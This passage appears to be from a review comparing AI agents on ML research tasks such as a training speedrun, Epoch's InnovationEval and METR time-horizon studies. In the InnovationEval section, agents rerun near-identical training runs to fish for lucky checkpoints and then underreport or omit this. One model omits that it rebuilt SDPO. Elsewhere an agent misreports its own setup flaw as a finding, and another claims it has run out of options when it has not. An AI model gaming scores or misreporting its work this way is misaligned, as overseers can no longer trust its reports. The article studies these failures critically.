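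Chance can explain the smaller gaps. Two sessions with the same model and harness typically ended up 54 steps apart after 24 hours. If that is the average gap and the results follow a normal distribution, the standard deviation between sessions is about 48 steps. By the formula used earlier for training runs, a researcher comparing averages would need only two sessions per model to detect a true gap as large as the 135 steps between the Opus models. Detecting one as small as Fable 5's 35-step lead over Opus 5 after a day would take about 30 sessions per model.

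Prime Intellect ran at least three sessions for most models, picked the most promising after about a day and continued only that one. Comparing these selected sessions instead of averages favors models that had more attempts. With a standard deviation of 48 steps, the best of ten sessions will on average be about 33 steps better than the best of three.

The harness seems to have mattered less for Kimi K3, which reached 2,930 steps in one harness and 2,974 in another. GLM 5.2 reached 3,150 steps, while the newer GLM 5.3 set no record. The two GLM models ran in different harnesses, so the difference may not be due to the model.

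### Similar ideas, better experiments

Almost every model found the same winning ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect attributes the gap between their results mainly to how the models ran and interpreted their experiments.

Unlike stronger models, weaker models treated their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on row normalization, which evens out the size of the weight updates, because of scaling bugs in its own code.

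Kimi K3 handled a similar problem much better. It tried an optimizer called SOAP and got a loss of 4.79, compared with about 3.31 for the usual method. K3 investigated by building a tiny test problem with a known solution. SOAP was slow there too, and its updates were almost perpendicular to the gradient, so they hardly reduced the error. K3 traced this to a running average that became invalid whenever SOAP changed its coordinates. Resetting the average brought the loss down to 3.57. K3 then rejected SOAP based on the repaired version's results.

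The models also handled noise differently. Weaker models rejected whole families of ideas after one seed and discarded gains too small to set a record alone. Stronger models tried borderline edits on three seeds and ran all eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. The sessions in which agents measured the noise themselves clustered near the top of the ranking.

The models used memory well when they stopped relying on old results that no longer applied. Opus 5 set a new record by revisiting β₂, a setting that controls how quickly the optimizer discounts past gradients, after the rest of its script had changed. Kimi K3 deleted two components that had helped it set its previous record, because a later change had made them useless. Fable 5 tested pairs of edits that worsened the score individually but improved it together. A keep-or-revert loop would normally discard both edits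 before trying the pair.

The study provides little evidence about premature stopping. The harness sent the goal again when a model got stuck, and Prime Intellect adjusted the restart logic during the study. Prime Intellect also chose which sessions to continue, so the number of days a model worked does not measure its persistence.

### Two weeks with earlier models

Prime Intellect ran a pilot on the same task in May 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex made about 10,000 runs over two weeks and used about 14,000 GPU-hours. Opus reached 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 reached 2,950, both better than the human baseline of 2,990 that Prime Intellect used for comparison.

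The two agents failed in opposite ways. Opus kept stopping to ask for directions, although it had instructions to start a research subagent instead. In its first session, it spent about 22 hours idle after stopping on its own. At one point it said it had run out of options and waited two and a half hours until a person told it to continue. It still had options, because it set better records in later sessions.

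GPT-5.5 almost never stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. This is surprising because the same model in the same harness left half its time unused in Kampa and colleagues' benchmark. How long a model works evidently depends on its task and instructions as well as on the model.

Both agents also made poor research decisions. They didn't always retune the learning rate when they tried a new optimizer, and Prime Intellect suspects they gave up on some good methods as a result. SOAP was one of the methods they dropped early, but both agents' best scripts later used it for part of the network. GPT-5.5 also stopped some runs before the learning rate had finished falling. The loss often drops a lot in that last phase, so a good edit can look bad if the run is stopped early.

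People stepped in about 100 times, mostly to check progress but sometimes to correct the agents. An early correction repeated the original written instruction to keep beating the latest record, not just to get below 3,500 steps.

Record-keeping was unreliable too. A Claude agent that monitored progress listed GPT-5.5's best result as 3,027 steps, although it had a valid result at 2,949. The monitor skipped that result because GPT-5.5 had not committed the code, but counted uncommitted runs by Opus.

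GPT-5.5's results in the two studies show how much the conditions matter. It got down to 2,950 steps in May but only to 3,234 in August. That 284-step difference is about twice the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 after one day. In May it could read human records, work for much longer and build on earlier sessions. In August it had no internet access and worked for about a day.

The human records probably account for much of the difference. In one stage of the pilot, the agents had to propose new ideas, and none of those ideas improved the baseline.

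### Other tests of two generations on one task

In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result of those with Opus 4.6, a 1.8-fold speedup. Random assignment makes this a fairer comparison than most, but participants could catch the model's mistakes, so the result doesn't show how often either model would fail alone.

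*fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a test on a small image-classification task, with each solution scored over 200 runs. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly shortened a training schedule that was longer than necessary, cutting it in every session from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9.0 and 9.75. Fable made more substantial changes, but it started from a better script. The older models couldn't improve that script, so they started from the previous record.

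### The speedrun winner fails to invent a method

In InnovationEval, Epoch AI tested whether agents could match a recent human invention, a training method called SDPO. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. SDPO trains a language model to learn from its own earlier mistakes. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the SDPO paper. Each got a strong baseline, 3,000 GPU-hours and instructions to develop a new training method that beat the baseline.

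Fable 5's method did not help. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying known techniques, but it also made training much slower. After Owen and Bye allowed for the extra time and excluded gains from repeated runs, the figure fell to 15%.

Both agents reran nearly identical training runs and picked lucky results. Fable 5 wrote that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved copies of the network. It mentioned the reruns only briefly in its report, and Sol didn't mention them at all. The transcripts show both models knew the reruns would inflate their scores, so Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, though Owen and Bye leave open how much was deliberate and how much was confusion.

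Fable 5 did much better on the speedrun than in InnovationEval, even though it used little more than half the GPU-hours (about 1,700, from 8.7 days on eight GPUs). The differences between the tasks may explain this. The speedrun rewards many small improvements, including known techniques, and its locked eight-seed test makes it hard to benefit from a lucky run. InnovationEval required a new method and let the agents write up their own results.

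The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, so their results are hard to compare with those of older models. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO, which its report did not mention. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper, so coming up with the method was not the only obstacle.

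### Failures of execution and failures of judgement

An agent fails in execution when it chooses a sensible experiment but carries it out wrongly, for example by writing a bug. It fails in judgement when it chooses a poor experiment or draws the wrong conclusion from a result. A failure of execution can lead to a failure of judgement, as when Grok 4.5 introduced a scaling bug and then abandoned row normalization because of it.

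Hong and colleagues saw the same combination in GPT-6 Astra. In a pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models instead of as a flaw in its own setup. A newer model may write code that always runs and still make this mistake.

Epoch repeated its test in November with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. In October, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had both scored 65%. That suggests rapid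 progress by Claude and none by GPT, but only if the tasks and grading stayed the same.

METR found a similar divide in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It doubles about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested, a clear advance on RE-Bench's 2024 results.

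Models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A time horizon also does not show how models fail. An agent can fail the same task by crashing, stopping early or reporting a lucky result, and all three would count the same in METR's headline figure.

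OpenAI's figures come from its researchers' daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates how often agents finish delegated tasks without help. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results:

| Time the task would take a person | Agents' success rate in March 2026 | In October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
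| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, which could account for some of the rise. In a made-up example, agents always complete 60% of debugging tasks and 10% of design tasks. If debugging grows from 26% to 72% of tasks, the overall success rate doubles from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). In ResearchGym, Claude Code waited hours for a crashed job, and better monitoring would have helped. But noticing that a run has failed is easier than deciding what to try next, and researchers at OpenAI still criticized the agents' research judgement.

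### Where comparable data are missing

None of these studies reports crash rates for successive models on the same training task with the software held fixed. AlphaLab and the benchmark by Kampa and colleagues each compared models available at about the same time, and the two counted failures differently. Prime Intellect describes how models reacted to crashes but not how often each model crashed.

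Data on silent failures are even harder to get, because someone has to find the bugs first. To compare models fairly, researchers could plant the same bugs in a training script, give the script to several generations of models and count how many bugs each model finds. To test whether agents introduce bugs themselves, reviewers would also have to inspect the agents' edits without knowing which model wrote them.

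The August speedrun can't be used to compare premature stopping, because Prime Intellect kept the models going to see how far each could get. That comparison would need a harness that lets every model stop on its own and never restarts it. Memory is also hard to compare, because the study gives examples of agents using old results well but doesn't count how often each model repeated a failed experiment without a reason.

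Researchers could fill some of these gaps without new training runs. Prime Intellect has published its agents' traces and a ledger of their runs, so anyone could count each model's crashes, repeated experiments and retests by the same rules.
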